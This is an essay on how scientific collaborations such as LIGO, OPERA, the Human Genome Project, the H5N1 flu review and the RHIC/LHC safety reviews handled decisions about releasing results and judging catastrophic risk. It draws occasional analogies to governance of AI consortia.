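On 14 September 2015, LIGO's upgraded detectors recorded another strong chirp. Many members suspected a fake, although nobody was supposed to plant one during that test period. Riles, a physicist at the University of Michigan, remembers sitting upright when a colleague confirmed on a conference call that the injection team had done nothing. Others wanted proof and asked to see the secret data channel. They found nothing there, then checked dozens of other channels in case a disgruntled colleague had planted a signal.

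Members could now begin with a procedure they had already practised. The LIGO Scientific Collaboration and Virgo Collaboration's *GW150914 Detection Case* (2015) goes through a numbered checklist covering possible disturbances from wind, aircraft and cosmic rays. One remaining task, a search for electromagnetic disturbances around the world that might have affected both detectors, follows the method used for the Big Dog.

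Even after the drill, some members again wanted to wait for a second event before claiming a detection, partly because they had little experience with the new detectors. A probable second signal on 12 October persuaded nearly everyone, and a clear one followed in December. LIGO announced the discovery in February 2016, five months after the first signal. Kanner and Weinstein remember the first days after that signal as surprisingly calm.

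Secret tests also need careful records. Fong, Cannon and colleagues (*GW070605*, 2026) searched LIGO's old public data with modern software and found what looked like two neutron stars merging in June 2007. They calculated that noise would produce such a strong candidate less than once in a billion years. Neither the public list of injections nor LIGO's internal records had an entry for that time.

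They found the explanation in a channel that recorded the signals LIGO used to move a mirror. Someone had planted a fake signal, apparently cut it off too early, and never documented it. Nobody noticed it at the time because only one detector was running, and LIGO's search software could not analyse data from a single detector. The channel was not public, so an outsider with only the published data could not have settled the question. An AI consortium that planted known faults in a model to test its evaluators would likewise need a reliable record of those faults.

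### OPERA and the faster-than-light neutrinos

The OPERA collaboration had to decide how much evidence was enough to publish after it had a sensational result. It had about 160 members in 30 groups and ran a 1,300-tonne detector at the underground Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy. It studied neutrinos, particles that pass through almost anything, which CERN sent to the detector through 730 kilometres of rock.

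The physicists had built the experiment to observe one type of neutrino turning into another. They later realised that they could also measure the particles' speed, using GPS-synchronised atomic clocks at both ends. According to Physics World's *‘Tension’ emerges within OPERA collaboration* (2011), they analysed more than 16,000 events and found that the neutrinos arrived 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) earlier than light would have. That speed, about 25 parts in a million faster than light, contradicted Einstein's special theory of relativity.

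The collaboration estimated a statistical error of 6.9 nanoseconds, due to the limited number of events, and a systematic error of 7.4 nanoseconds, due to known imperfections in the equipment and method. Physicists usually combine independent errors by adding their squares and taking the square root, which gives about 10.1 nanoseconds here. The apparent effect was six times that, and the chance of a random error as large as the effect is about one in a billion. But the calculation covers only errors that someone has thought of, so the 7.4 nanoseconds would not include the effect of a bad connection that nobody suspected.

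In early September 2011, several OPERA group leaders wanted more tests before any announcement. The Spokesperson, Antonio Ereditato, proposed posting a preprint (a paper not yet reviewed by a journal), presenting the result in seminars, and submitting it to a journal later. The discussion became heated, so OPERA held a vote, and a majority supported the plan. About ten senior members, out of roughly 170 people who could have signed the preprint, left their names off. Opposition grew after the announcement on 23 September made headlines around the world. One anonymous member estimated that up to half of the collaboration opposed immediate submission to a journal.

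The dissenters had specific tests in mind, which might have taken several months. One was to analyze the arrival times again using electric charge in the detector instead of light, which required measuring the timing cables very precisely. Another was an independent check of the statistics. OPERA could not time individual neutrinos over the whole trip, so it inferred their travel time by comparing the pattern of arrivals with the pattern of protons that had produced them at CERN.

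OPERA found the problem the following winter. *Embattled 'Faster-than-Light' Neutrino Experiment Leaders Step Down* (Reich, 2012) describes two faults. The first was a faulty connection that delayed the GPS signal on its way through an 8-kilometre optical fibre to the underground master clock. Measurements in December 2011 showed that the signal took 73 nanoseconds longer than it had during calibration in 2006, which made the neutrinos seem early by the same amount. The second was that the master clock ran fast by 124 nanoseconds per second, which offset part of the first error. Together the faults produced an error of about 60 nanoseconds, nearly the whole effect. When OPERA and three other experiments at Gran Sasso repeated the measurement in May 2012, they found no sign that neutrinos travelled faster than light.

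By then OPERA had lost its leaders. At the end of March 2012 its board held votes of no confidence in Ereditato and in Dario Autiero, the physics coordinator. Commissariat reports in *Spokesperson for the OPERA collaboration resigns* that 55% voted against Ereditato, short of the 67% needed to remove him. Both men resigned anyway. Luca Stanco, who led the Padua group and had not signed the preprint, said many members thought Ereditato had failed to make clear that the result was preliminary.

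### Should OPERA have waited?

Caren Hagner, who led the Hamburg group and did not sign the paper, argued that OPERA should finish its own checks before submitting it to a journal. "There are so many things that people outside can't check," she told Physics World. The faults supported her argument. A theorist could explain why the result was unlikely, and physicists on MINOS, a rival experiment in the United States, hoped to test it within four to six months, but only OPERA's members could examine the connection on its fibre. They found the fault within about three months of the announcement.

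Ereditato replied that OPERA was right to release an "uncomfortable" result for scrutiny and then look for an error that might explain it. This is a good argument against suppressing a result because it conflicts with accepted theory. Physicists who published only the surprising results they could fully explain would miss some real discoveries. The announcement may also have given OPERA's members a stronger motive to keep looking for an error, and the episode did little lasting damage to physics.

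But Hagner wanted only a delay of some months, for checks that the collaboration already knew how to do. Ereditato told Physics World that "as experimentalists we have done everything we can", while his colleagues were listing tests they had not finished. On the evidence available in September 2011, Hagner had the better case. OPERA could have presented the result as clearly preliminary and asked outsiders for help, as Stanco seems to have wanted, although the press might still have treated it as a discovery.

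Oddly, the voting rules also required only a majority to announce a result that would have overturned modern physics, but two-thirds to remove the person who led the announcement. A collaboration might reasonably require the larger majority for decisions that are hard to reverse.

As an additional safeguard, under the 2023 handbook, LIGO should accompany any new discovery with a public release of the relevant data, such as about an hour of recordings around a brief signal. Outsiders can then repeat much of the analysis, but this does not fully answer Hagner, because the decisive evidence may be in a channel that only insiders can see, as Fong and colleagues discovered with the fake signal from 2007.

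Both arguments apply to AI. Outside researchers can find faults in a released model that its developers missed, which supports Ereditato's argument. But they usually can't inspect the training data or the full record of the developer's safety tests, so Hagner's point holds too. Ereditato's approach also depends on being able to correct a mistake afterwards, as OPERA did, and a developer can't do that once people have downloaded the weights.

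### What does refusing to sign achieve?

The dissenters at OPERA withheld their names from the preprint. This did not stop its release, but it let them avoid responsibility for a claim they thought premature and showed other physicists that the collaboration was divided. Physicists noticed the missing names partly because the dissenters were senior members of a fairly small group and some of them explained their reasons to reporters. A few missing names on a paper with more than a thousand authors would probably attract no attention.

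At LIGO, a missing name is an even weaker sign of disagreement. Members may ask to leave their names off a paper, but under the 2018 policy the collaboration does not treat this as disagreement unless they say so. This is sensible, since someone may decline because they contributed little to the work, but it means that readers can't tell why a name is missing.

Whether opting out can influence the decision to publish also depends on its timing. In the 2015 procedure, members could opt out when the draft first went round for comment. If they had serious doubts about the science, the Spokesperson and the chairs of the publications committee could choose to pass these on to the reviewers and the Executive Committee before it decided. Under the 2023 rules, members opt out during the last week, after the Management Team has approved the paper. They can still report a serious error then, but withholding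 a name cannot by itself influence the approval. A member who wants to change the decision needs to object earlier, with reasons that the reviewers have to address.

Refusing to sign is also harder for some people than for others. A professor with many publications can easily do without one more, but a doctoral student may need the paper to get a job. The absence of junior names from a list of dissenters is therefore poor evidence that junior members agree.

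A dispute over names can have much more effect when it involves whole institutes. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, members of the LHC experiments disagreed about whether their papers should keep listing Russian and Belarusian institutes. Some did not want to appear beside institutes from states that were waging or supporting the war, while others did not want to punish colleagues for their governments' actions. The experiments kept posting preprints under the collaboration's name, without the usual author list, but held back journal publication while they looked for a solution.

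They reached a compromise in early 2023. Papers would still name the scientists from the Russian and Belarusian institutes, but would replace each institute's name with a general note that the scientist's institute had a cooperation agreement with CERN. This credited the scientists without publicly recognizing their institutes.

This dispute delayed formal publication for about a year, although nobody in it was questioning the physics. The members who objected had leverage that the dissenters at OPERA lacked, because the experiments would not publish in journals without a single author list that everyone could accept. OPERA had let each person decide whether to sign, so it could go ahead without those who refused.

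## What happens when sharing is a duty, or a danger?

At LIGO and OPERA, scientists decided when a result was ready to release. The Human Genome Project denied its own scientists most of that choice. CERN's founding convention also requires it to publish, but the genome project added a deadline. From 1996, its centres were supposed to put new human DNA sequence online within about a day of producing it, long before anyone wrote a paper about it.

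### The Bermuda Principles

Geneticists usually shared data when they published, but those racing to find disease genes sometimes kept it from competitors even after that. In the early 1990s the Human Genome Project's two US funders, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy, asked for release within six months. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the much stricter rule that followed to John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who were sequencing the DNA of a small worm and already released their data daily. They proposed the same practice for human DNA in February 1996, at a meeting of about 50 scientists and officials in Bermuda. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity that paid for much of the sequencing, hosted the meeting.

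The U.S. Department of Energy's *Policies on Release of Human Genomic Sequence Data* reproduces the agreement reached at the meeting. Under that agreement, all human sequence from large publicly funded centres should be free and in the public domain. Centres should release assembled stretches longer than 1,000 bases (the chemical letters of DNA) as soon as possible, and some would do so automatically every day. They should send finished sequence to the public databases immediately.

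A second meeting in 1997 set a quality standard of no more than one error in 10,000 bases for most sequence. It also limited how much of the genome a centre could reserve for itself. A claim lasted a year at most and could cover only about three times as much sequence as the centre had released in the previous year.

Supporters wanted such speed so that centres could avoid repeating each other's work and outsiders could spot errors early. Publication also made it harder for anyone to patent a gene whose function nobody yet understood. And the rule stopped the large centres from using their own data before others could see it. Elbert Branscomb, who led the Department of Energy's sequencing institute, recalled that staff had to "sequence blind" and release everything, however valuable the gene they had just found.

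Maynard Olson, a geneticist at the University of Washington, boycotted the meeting. He argued that a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to work out whether its machine was running properly. Craig Venter and Mark Adams worked at The Institute for Genomic Research, a non-profit laboratory in Maryland that had a grant from the project. They didn't mind if some centres released data every night, but objected to requiring it of everyone. Sulston answered that centres would label the early data as unfinished, and anyone who distrusted it could wait for the final version.

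Like Caren Hagner at OPERA, Olson wanted scientists to finish their checks before sharing their results. But OPERA's error made headlines around the world, while an error in a draft sequence mostly inconvenienced specialists who knew it was a draft. Sulston had the better case because mistakes in the sequence were easy to correct.

### How the funders made it stick

The meeting could not bind anyone. Participants voted by a show of hands, in a personal capacity. Francis Collins, who led the US genome institute, later said that most people in the room had no authority to decide. Official reports called the vote unanimous, though Olson doubts that even a majority really agreed.

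The rule became binding when funders wrote it into their grants. Six weeks after the meeting, NHGRI (1996) made rapid release "a condition of the award" for its first large human sequencing projects. It could not simply ban patents, because the US Bayh-Dole Act lets grantees keep the rights to their inventions. Instead it said it would monitor patent filings and might seek to restrict those rights in future grants if the softer approach failed. In April 1997 it set a 24-hour deadline for releasing stretches of 2,000 bases or more. Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, notes that a centre that broke the rules could expect this to count against it in later grant reviews.

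The Wellcome Trust imposed a similar condition. According to Maxson Jones and colleagues, the Trust and NIH paid for 90% of the human sequencing and could have finished it without partners, so they could credibly threaten to exclude a country that refused to comply.

The clearest test came in Germany, where the research ministry let scientists keep data confidential for up to six months, then gave a group of eight companies three months of privileged access. In March 1997 Collins and a senior Department of Energy official wrote to the ministry that, if this continued, the German programme would by definition not be part of the Human Genome Project. André Rosenthal, a leader of the German sequencing work, threatened to refuse a grant of nearly 20 million marks unless he could publish immediately. By early 1998 the ministry had exempted its sequencing centres from the policy. It later said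 it could not trace any patents to the companies' head start, so Germany may have given up very little.

Japan received a similar letter in 1998, because finished sequence could go unreleased there for up to six months. The Japanese funding agency never adopted a new written policy but allowed its scientists to comply. France's national centre followed the rules for its own projects, but its director could not promise the same for joint projects with other French laboratories. China joined in 1999 on condition that its funders accepted daily release.

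Practice was looser than the rule. In 1997 some centres were releasing data only every three months, and technical problems continued into 1998. Pressure from funders changed what governments would allow, but it could not speed up struggling laboratories. Maxson Jones and colleagues conclude that few centres ever managed daily release, especially before 1998, and that the more important result was release well before publication.

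A sponsor of a joint AI project could use the same method for the opposite purpose, supplying money or chips only if members keep a model's weights private until a review is complete. This would work best if one or two sponsors provided most of the resources, as NIH and the Wellcome Trust did. In a project like ITER, where every member supplies parts the others need, a threat to exclude a member would be much less believable.

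### Celera and the limits of a funding condition

Grant conditions don't bind researchers who can do without the money. In May 1998 Venter announced a private company, later called Celera Genomics, that would sequence the human genome faster and more cheaply than the public project. He planned to sell access to a database and to patent a limited number of genes. Celera promised to release its data every three months but never did, though it could download and use the public project's data every day.

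The public project sped up in response. It concentrated the work in five large centres, planned a draft for 2001 and moved its final deadline from 2005 to 2003. Its leaders also cited their daily data release when defending their budget before Congress, arguing that a company could change its access policy whenever its shareholders wished.

The dispute was at its most intense when *Science* agreed to publish Celera's genome while the company kept the data on its own website. Most journals required authors to deposit DNA sequences in a public database such as GenBank. Genome Biology (2000) sets out the terms. Academic researchers could download up to a million bases for free and publish or even patent what they found, but had to apply for larger amounts. Companies could look at the data but faced restrictions on commercial use. *Science* would hold a copy of the database, and its editor, Donald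 Kennedy, said he would release it if Celera clearly broke its promises.

Kennedy defended the deal by arguing that Celera might otherwise have withheld the data. This was a fair point, because the journal's only leverage over Celera was the offer of publication. But granting one exception soon leads others to ask for the same. In an interview with Russo for *Data-Sharing Forum Attracts a Crowd*, Kennedy called the deal "an aberration" but would not rule out a repeat. Twenty scientists, including Sulston and Waterston, wrote to the journal's advisers to oppose any more exceptions. Genome Biology's *Publication with a pinch of privatization* (2002) reports that in April 2002 *Science* nonetheless allowed Syngenta to publish the rice genome while keeping its data on a private database. Kennedy admitted that nobody had a system for checking whether users kept to the terms.

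Williams measured how Celera's restrictions affected later research. Celera sequenced about 1,700 of the roughly 27,900 known human genes before the public project did. Its restrictions applied to these genes until the public project sequenced them again in 2002 or 2003. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each of these genes, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in 2001. About 3% of the Celera genes were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

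Part of that gap might not be due to Celera, because the public project had first targeted genes with known medical importance. Williams therefore accounted for how much scientists had written about each gene before anyone sequenced it, followed the same genes before and after the restrictions ended, and compared genes that became public in 2002 with those that became public in 2003. She concluded that Celera's terms had reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30%. Genes that stayed restricted for an extra year were still behind on one measure of scientific knowledge several years later.

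This is good evidence that even short restrictions can do harm. As Williams acknowledges, it doesn't show that Celera did more harm than good, because competition from the company may have sped up the sequencing of the whole genome. It also doesn't show that a 24-hour deadline was necessary. Celera's restrictions lasted one or two years, so we can't learn from the study whether releasing data after a month would have been nearly as good as releasing it overnight.

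### Who publishes first?

Daily release let anyone download the data and publish an analysis before the scientists who had done the sequencing, whose careers depended on papers. The problem grew in December 2000, when NHGRI also required weekly release of raw data from projects that assemble a genome only at the end. To protect the scientists, the institute let them attach a notice asking others not to publish a whole-genome analysis first. By early 2002 scientists were arguing over whether such notices were compatible with open data.

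The Wellcome Trust brought about 40 people to Fort Lauderdale, Florida, in January 2003 to settle the matter. Their report, the Wellcome Trust's *Sharing Data from Large-scale Biological Research Projects* (2003), extended rapid release to other "community resource projects", meaning projects whose main purpose is to produce data or materials for everyone. It divided responsibility three ways:

- Funders should require free release as a condition of funding, and give producers enough money to analyse their own data.
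- Producers should release data immediately and without restrictions. They should also publish an early description of the project, which others could cite.
- Users should credit the producers and respect their interest in publishing their own analysis.

The report acknowledged that guaranteeing producers the first publication would require restrictions that defeated the purpose of open release. NHGRI (2003) told producers to accept occasional bad behaviour as a "necessary risk". The agreement was therefore lopsided. A funder could punish a producer who withheld data, but a user who published first faced little more than disapproval unless a journal or its reviewers objected. Someone who releases an AI model under a licence has a similar problem if nobody checks how people use the model.

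The compromise kept the data open, but according to the Berkeley Lab's *Updating the Genome Data Sharing Agreement* (2019), the lack of defined policies on data use led to years of debate, including over whether the agreement had tacitly given producers the right to publish first.

### An ethics budget without a vote

The Bermuda rules concerned who could use the sequence, but the project also raised questions about how people might use it. An employer or insurer might discriminate against someone whose genes suggested a future illness. James Watson, the project's first US director, set aside 3% of the budget to study the project's ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI), and the share rose to 5% in the early 1990s. According to *Challenges and opportunities for ELSI early career researchers*, Congress required NIH to spend "not less than" that share, which led to the largest investment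 ever made in bioethics research. At one point NHGRI committed more than $18 million a year.

A working group set up in 1989 guided the programme but had no power over the sequencing. Hanna (1995), in *The Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications Program*, quotes one member, Thomas Murray, as warning that the programme did not guarantee that all was well with the genome project. Murray also stressed that the group was not a regulator and could not speak for the public. Watson was blunter about his own motives, saying of the programme, "It kept us from being attacked" (quoted in *Grand Challenges in Global Health*).

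The group's weakness became obvious in February 1996, the month of the Bermuda meeting. Collins had vetoed its plan for a book of essays on genetics and behaviour, and its chair, Lori Andrews, resigned, complaining of interference with its budget and public positions. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* reports that she also accused Collins of starting to "stack" the group by adding a genome scientist without its consent. Collins denied stopping members from expressing opinions, but said the group's autonomy had to have some limits because it was not a free-standing commission. Troy Duster, a sociologist who temporarily replaced Andrews, wanted the group to be independent of the genome institute and suggested splitting the budget equally between sequencing and its social consequences.

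An official evaluation published by NHGRI found that the group's tasks were too broad for any single body, and that the group was poorly placed to make policy of wider importance. The evaluation recommended dividing the work among several committees. The group stopped giving guidance in 1997.

The original design was defensible, because a few unelected scholars had no obvious right to halt a project that Congress had approved, and their grants paid for research that might otherwise not have happened. But Duster's larger budget would not have solved the problem Andrews described, because the group would still have answered to the people it was meant to advise. An AI consortium that reserved 5% of its budget for safety research would learn more about its models, but outsiders would have no more reason to trust its release decisions unless the safety researchers could also delay a release.

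### The bird flu papers

The genome project's leaders saw delay as the main danger. In 2011, by contrast, critics feared that two research teams' results could help someone cause a pandemic. These were small teams, not consortia, but their case is useful here because big physics collaborations have rarely had to ask whether publication could be dangerous.

Two NIH-funded teams studied whether H5N1, a strain of bird flu, could spread between mammals. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. By October 2011, they had finished the work and submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The US government only then asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of independent experts, to review the papers.

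In December the board advised the journals to publish the papers without key details. It feared that someone could use the details in a bioterror attack, and that full publication would lead more laboratories to work with the viruses, which would make an accidental release more likely (Butler and Ledford, 2012, *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*).

On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in this kind of work to give governments and scientists time to discuss it. The pause lasted about a year. It was a concession, but it applied only to future experiments and did not settle what to do with the two finished papers. In February, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favored publishing both in full after a delay rather than publishing shortened versions immediately.

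The authors revised their papers and supplied more data, and the board met again on 29 and 30 March. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and a 12 to 6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's after further scientific review and revision. The Secretary of Health and Human Services accepted this advice in April, and the papers appeared in May and June.

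The board may well have been right to change its mind, since it had new information. But a third of those voting still opposed publishing Fouchier's results, and no later vote could have withdrawn them once they were published. If the board had refused again, the authors could have revised the paper and asked a third time. Persistent authors have an advantage over a reviewer in this position because they can resubmit after each refusal and need only one approval.

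### Why the review had few options left

The board saw the papers too late to suggest a safer experiment or ask whether anyone should do the work. The viruses already existed, and the two teams, the journals' editors and probably some of their referees knew how the researchers had made them. The board could only recommend publishing the papers in full, in part or not at all, and none of these options would make the laboratories safer.

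Partial publication was difficult because health officials and flu scientists had good reasons to want the missing details. Someone would have had to decide who in dozens of countries could see them, and stop those people from passing them on. Such a system would have been much easier to design before a finished paper was waiting for a decision.

The board also had no power to enforce its advice. Its recommendations went to the NIH director and the health secretary. According to *H5N1*, an online timeline of the dispute, any redaction depended on the two journals' editors cooperating. One of the teams was in the Netherlands, where US officials had even less authority.

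NIH had much more leverage before the risky work began. It funded both flu studies and could have made its grants conditional on a review before that work started, just as it had set its terms for the genome centres at the start of their grants. Instead, it asked its main questions after it had spent the money, when it had little left to withhold.

The US government moved towards earlier review during the dispute. On 29 March 2012, the first day of the board's second meeting, it issued a policy on "dual use research of concern", meaning biological research that others could directly misuse to cause serious harm. Federal agencies had to identify projects they were funding or considering that involved both certain kinds of experiment and any of 15 dangerous microbes and toxins, and agree on ways to reduce the risk. In 2013 the health department also began requiring a special review of some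 H5N1 proposals before funding them.

Early review has its own weakness because nobody yet knows what the experiment will find. A panel reviewing a proposal may miss a danger that becomes obvious halfway through the work, or block a project that would have turned out to be harmless. The 2012 policy partly dealt with this by covering projects already under way as well as new proposals.

An AI consortium would face the same trade-off. Before training, its reviewers could only estimate a model's capabilities. After training, they could test the model, but by then someone could steal or leak the weights. The consortium would therefore need reviews at several points during training, and its sponsors would need to withhold enough money or computing time for a refusal at each review to matter.

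## Who judges whether an experiment could cause a catastrophe?

The reviewers of the bird flu papers mainly feared that other people might misuse the results. In particle physics, critics have feared that an experiment itself could destroy the Earth. Nearly all the physicists who studied the question thought this was impossible or close to it, but most of the people qualified to judge also wanted the experiments to go ahead.

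### Strangelets, black holes and cosmic rays

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, began colliding gold nuclei in 2000. The LHC collides protons, and sometimes lead nuclei, at much higher energies. Critics worried that collisions in these machines might create one of two objects that nobody has ever observed. The first was a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that contains "strange" quarks as well as the two kinds of quark in ordinary atoms. A stable, negatively charged strangelet could pull in atomic nuclei, turn them into more strange matter, and keep growing until it had converted the whole planet. The second was a microscopic black hole, which, if it did not vanish at once, might settle inside the Earth and slowly swallow it.

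The main argument for the LHC's safety is that similar collisions have long occurred in nature without causing a catastrophe. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, constantly strike planets and stars, and some of them collide with more energy than the LHC can supply. According to the CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*, the Earth has survived about 100,000 times as many of these collisions as the LHC's experiments would produce in total, and the Sun about a billion times as many.

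The comparison is imperfect, however, because a cosmic ray hits a stationary target. Anything it creates therefore flies onwards at great speed and might break up or pass straight through the Earth. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and their momentum largely cancels out, so a new object could be slow enough to stay on Earth. Much of the later safety work was an attempt to address this difference.

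### The first reviews

Physicists at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California dealt with an earlier version of the fear in private. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (Kapusta, 2008) describes a committee of seven that met in January 1978 to consider whether the Bevalac, the laboratory's accelerator, could create a super-dense form of nuclear matter that would consume everything around it. Three of the seven worked at the laboratory or had retired from it, and a fourth, T. D. Lee, had helped to develop the theory that raised the possibility. After a day and a half, all seven agreed that it would not happen. Their one-page report hardly circulated, and when Kapusta asked for a copy years later, the director's office could not find one.

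In 1999 a reader asked in *Scientific American* whether Brookhaven's RHIC collider might create a black hole. Frank Wilczek, a theorist who later won a Nobel Prize, replied that this was not credible, but that strangelets were a "speculative but quite respectable possibility", though he thought a disaster implausible. Newspapers took up the story, and Brookhaven had to respond in public. Its director, John Marburger, asked Wilczek and three other physicists to investigate. Physics Today's *Experts Dismiss Doomsday Scenarios for RHIC* reports their conclusion that existing evidence "firmly excluded" the feared disasters. Three theorists at CERN, which also planned to collide heavy nuclei, wrote a separate paper that also called RHIC safe.

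Both teams gave theoretical reasons to doubt that dangerous strangelets exist. Strange quarks are heavier than up and down quarks, so a stable lump should contain slightly fewer of them. The lump would then have a positive charge and repel nuclei instead of attracting them. For astronomical evidence, the Brookhaven panel relied on the Moon, which has survived 4.5 billion years of cosmic rays. The CERN theorists pointed out that a fast strangelet might break up inside the Moon before it could grow, so they considered collisions between cosmic rays in open space instead. Strangelets produced there would gradually slow down and end up inside newly forming stars. They would destroy those stars, so the number of exploding stars that astronomers see limits how often this can happen.

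### How small a risk is small enough?

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Kent (2003) set aside the theoretical arguments and asked whether this astronomical evidence was reassuring on its own. The CERN theorists had calculated that the chance of disaster over RHIC's planned ten years was below 2 in 100 million. The true risk could be zero, but to judge whether this upper limit is reassuring, people have to consider what they would think of a risk that large. With a world population of six billion, it would mean 120 expected deaths. Kent thought it clear that no government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

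The Brookhaven panel's limits on the risk depended on its assumptions, and a cautious set allowed a risk of about 1 in 10,000. The panel at first described this as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent guessed that this remark came from a mathematical confusion. If a disaster at RHIC were almost certain, cosmic rays would have created about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving them all would be e<sup>−10,000</sup>, or practically zero. The Moon's existence therefore rules out a near-certain disaster. But if the chance of disaster at RHIC were only 1 in 10,000, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon would be one, and the Moon's chance of survival would be e<sup>−1</sup>, or about 37%. That is high enough that the Moon's existence cannot rule out a risk of that size.

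After Kent's criticism, the panel refined its calculation to a limit of about 1 in 100,000, which still allows 60,000 expected deaths. It withdrew the reassuring description and said it would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. It still considered the theoretical arguments sufficient, and may well have been right. But Kent understood that the US government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the original report. As far as he knew, Brookhaven never sought a new authorisation, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the old version.

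Kent then compared these limits with an official safety standard. Britain's radiation protection board wanted operators of nuclear waste sites to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it fell below one in a million a year, typically for an accident that would kill fewer than ten people. If killing six billion people is at least a billion times worse, a consistent policy would require a risk far below 10<sup>−15</sup> a year. If future generations count too, Kent's rough calculation lowers this to 10<sup>−22</sup>. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, notes that US regulators often act against private companies over a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person, while US law largely leaves agencies to judge the risks of their own experiments.

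Alvaro de Rújula, who led the CERN theorists, called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. Some people at CERN and Brookhaven discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk was acceptable if it was smaller than the natural risk of extinction by an asteroid, about one in a billion a year. Kent replied that an unavoidable danger does not normally justify imposing an avoidable one on people who have not agreed to it. He accepted that the benefits of an experiment might justify some risk, but nobody had made that case for RHIC, whose defenders had instead said that the risk was negligible.

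Kent's numerical standard may be impossible to meet, since it is hard to imagine being that sure of any argument. His point about who sets the standard is stronger. At RHIC, physicists and administrators developed their own criteria while they were waiting to start the machine, without consulting the public or risk specialists. He wanted people to agree on acceptable limits well before a risky experiment, and to begin the research early, with experts who had no stake in the result. This would satisfy two of the tests of a credible decision: independence from the outcome and rules fixed beforehand.

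### Reports written to reassure

The Italian physicist Francesco Calogero doubted his colleagues' candour. He had been secretary general of the Pugwash Conferences, a movement of scientists against nuclear weapons, and had accepted its Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. In a 2000 article, quoted in *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009), he complained that the RHIC reports sometimes seemed "biased towards allaying fears". He wrote that in private discussions, most colleagues seemed to care more about the effect of their words on the public than about complete objectivity.

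Calogero suggested appointing a "blue team" to try to assess the danger objectively and a "red team" to make a genuine effort to prove that the experiment was dangerous. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) recommends the same method, with several rounds in which the teams criticise each other and revise their work. The method would give some insiders the job of finding fault, so it would not require experts without loyalties, who may not exist in a small field.

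Richard Posner, a US federal appeals judge, noted in *Catastrophe* (2004) that the members of Brookhaven's panel either planned to take part in RHIC's experiments or had a strong interest in them. His own cost-benefit analysis suggested that RHIC was probably not worth the risk. He proposed that Congress consider a federal board to review research in fields such as high-energy physics and nanotechnology, with the power to forbid any project that created an undue risk to human survival.

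Kapusta defended the panel. As far as he knew, its two experimenters had never worked in the same collaboration, and its two theorists had never written a paper together before the report. He also thought his colleagues would regard the panel as fair because physicists enjoy attacking each other's calculations. But this shows only that the members were independent of one another. Posner complained that all four wanted the experiment to run, and independent people can still share that wish. Kapusta did see some merit in Posner's lawyerly approach, in which opposing sides each make the best case they can.

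An AI consortium could staff its red team from institutes that had not trained the model. The team would need full access to the model and enough computing power to test it properly, and a body like Posner's board would have to act on the team's findings.

### The chain of review at the LHC

CERN's reviews passed through more hands than Brookhaven's:

| Date | Reviewers | Connection to CERN |
|---|---|---|
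| 2003 | LHC Safety Study Group, six physicists | One worked at CERN |
| 2008 | LHC Safety Assessment Group, five physicists | At least four worked in CERN's theory division |
| 2008 | Panel of the Scientific Policy Committee, five physicists | External scientists who advised the CERN Council |
| June 2008 | CERN Council | Delegates of the 20 member governments |

Sources disagree about the second group. Johnson counts all five members as CERN theorists, whereas CERN (2008) says that scientists from the Russian Academy of Sciences and the University of California, Santa Barbara, helped to prepare the report. The Russian Academy scientist is probably Igor Tkachev, whose CERN affiliation is no longer listed in the revised version. The Santa Barbara scientist is Steven Giddings, who wrote the main supporting paper with Michelangelo Mangano, a CERN theorist and member of the group. Giddings did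 not work for CERN at the time, but CERN had already approved his application for a visiting post, which he held in 2009.

The President of the Council asked the Scientific Policy Committee for an independent opinion on both documents. The committee's panel included Gerard 't Hooft, a Nobel laureate, and the full committee of 20 unanimously endorsed the panel's conclusions. This process improved on Brookhaven's review because competent people who did not work for the laboratory checked the argument and reported to the body that could stop the machine.

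The committee was still not a disinterested judge, since its usual job was to advise on CERN's scientific programme, and CERN physicists had largely written the safety case it examined. CERN did not commission anyone to write the opposing case, and the Council had no agreed limit on acceptable risk to compare with the findings. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, reports that CERN told its officials to describe the probability of disaster as zero, not as very small. A reasonable argument for this is that the public can easily mistake an upper bound for an estimate. But without a number, nobody could have applied a risk limit even if the Council had set one.

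John Ellis, one of the group's five members, told Physics World in 2010 that such reviews had no scientific motivation and were "a foregone conclusion". He meant that the cosmic-ray argument had already settled the matter, although he accepted that the community could expect CERN to demonstrate it. Critics could still use the remark as evidence that the group had prejudged the question.

Physicists also had reason to fear public alarm. In 1993 the US Congress had cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a larger machine in Texas, after spending $2 billion. Mangano said in a 2008 talk that most of CERN's member governments were "desperately waiting for the right opportunity to shut down the place". If he was right, the Council may have had less at stake in the outcome than the physicists who advised it. Fear of public alarm would also have given those physicists a strong motive not to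 admit any doubt.

### The argument from dead stars

CERN's case for safety changed as physicists learned more about black holes. In 1999 the Brookhaven panel said that no collider in the foreseeable future would be powerful enough to make a black hole. Two years later, two teams of theorists showed that the LHC might make them if space has extra, hidden dimensions. Giddings, who was on one of the teams, suggested it could make one every second.

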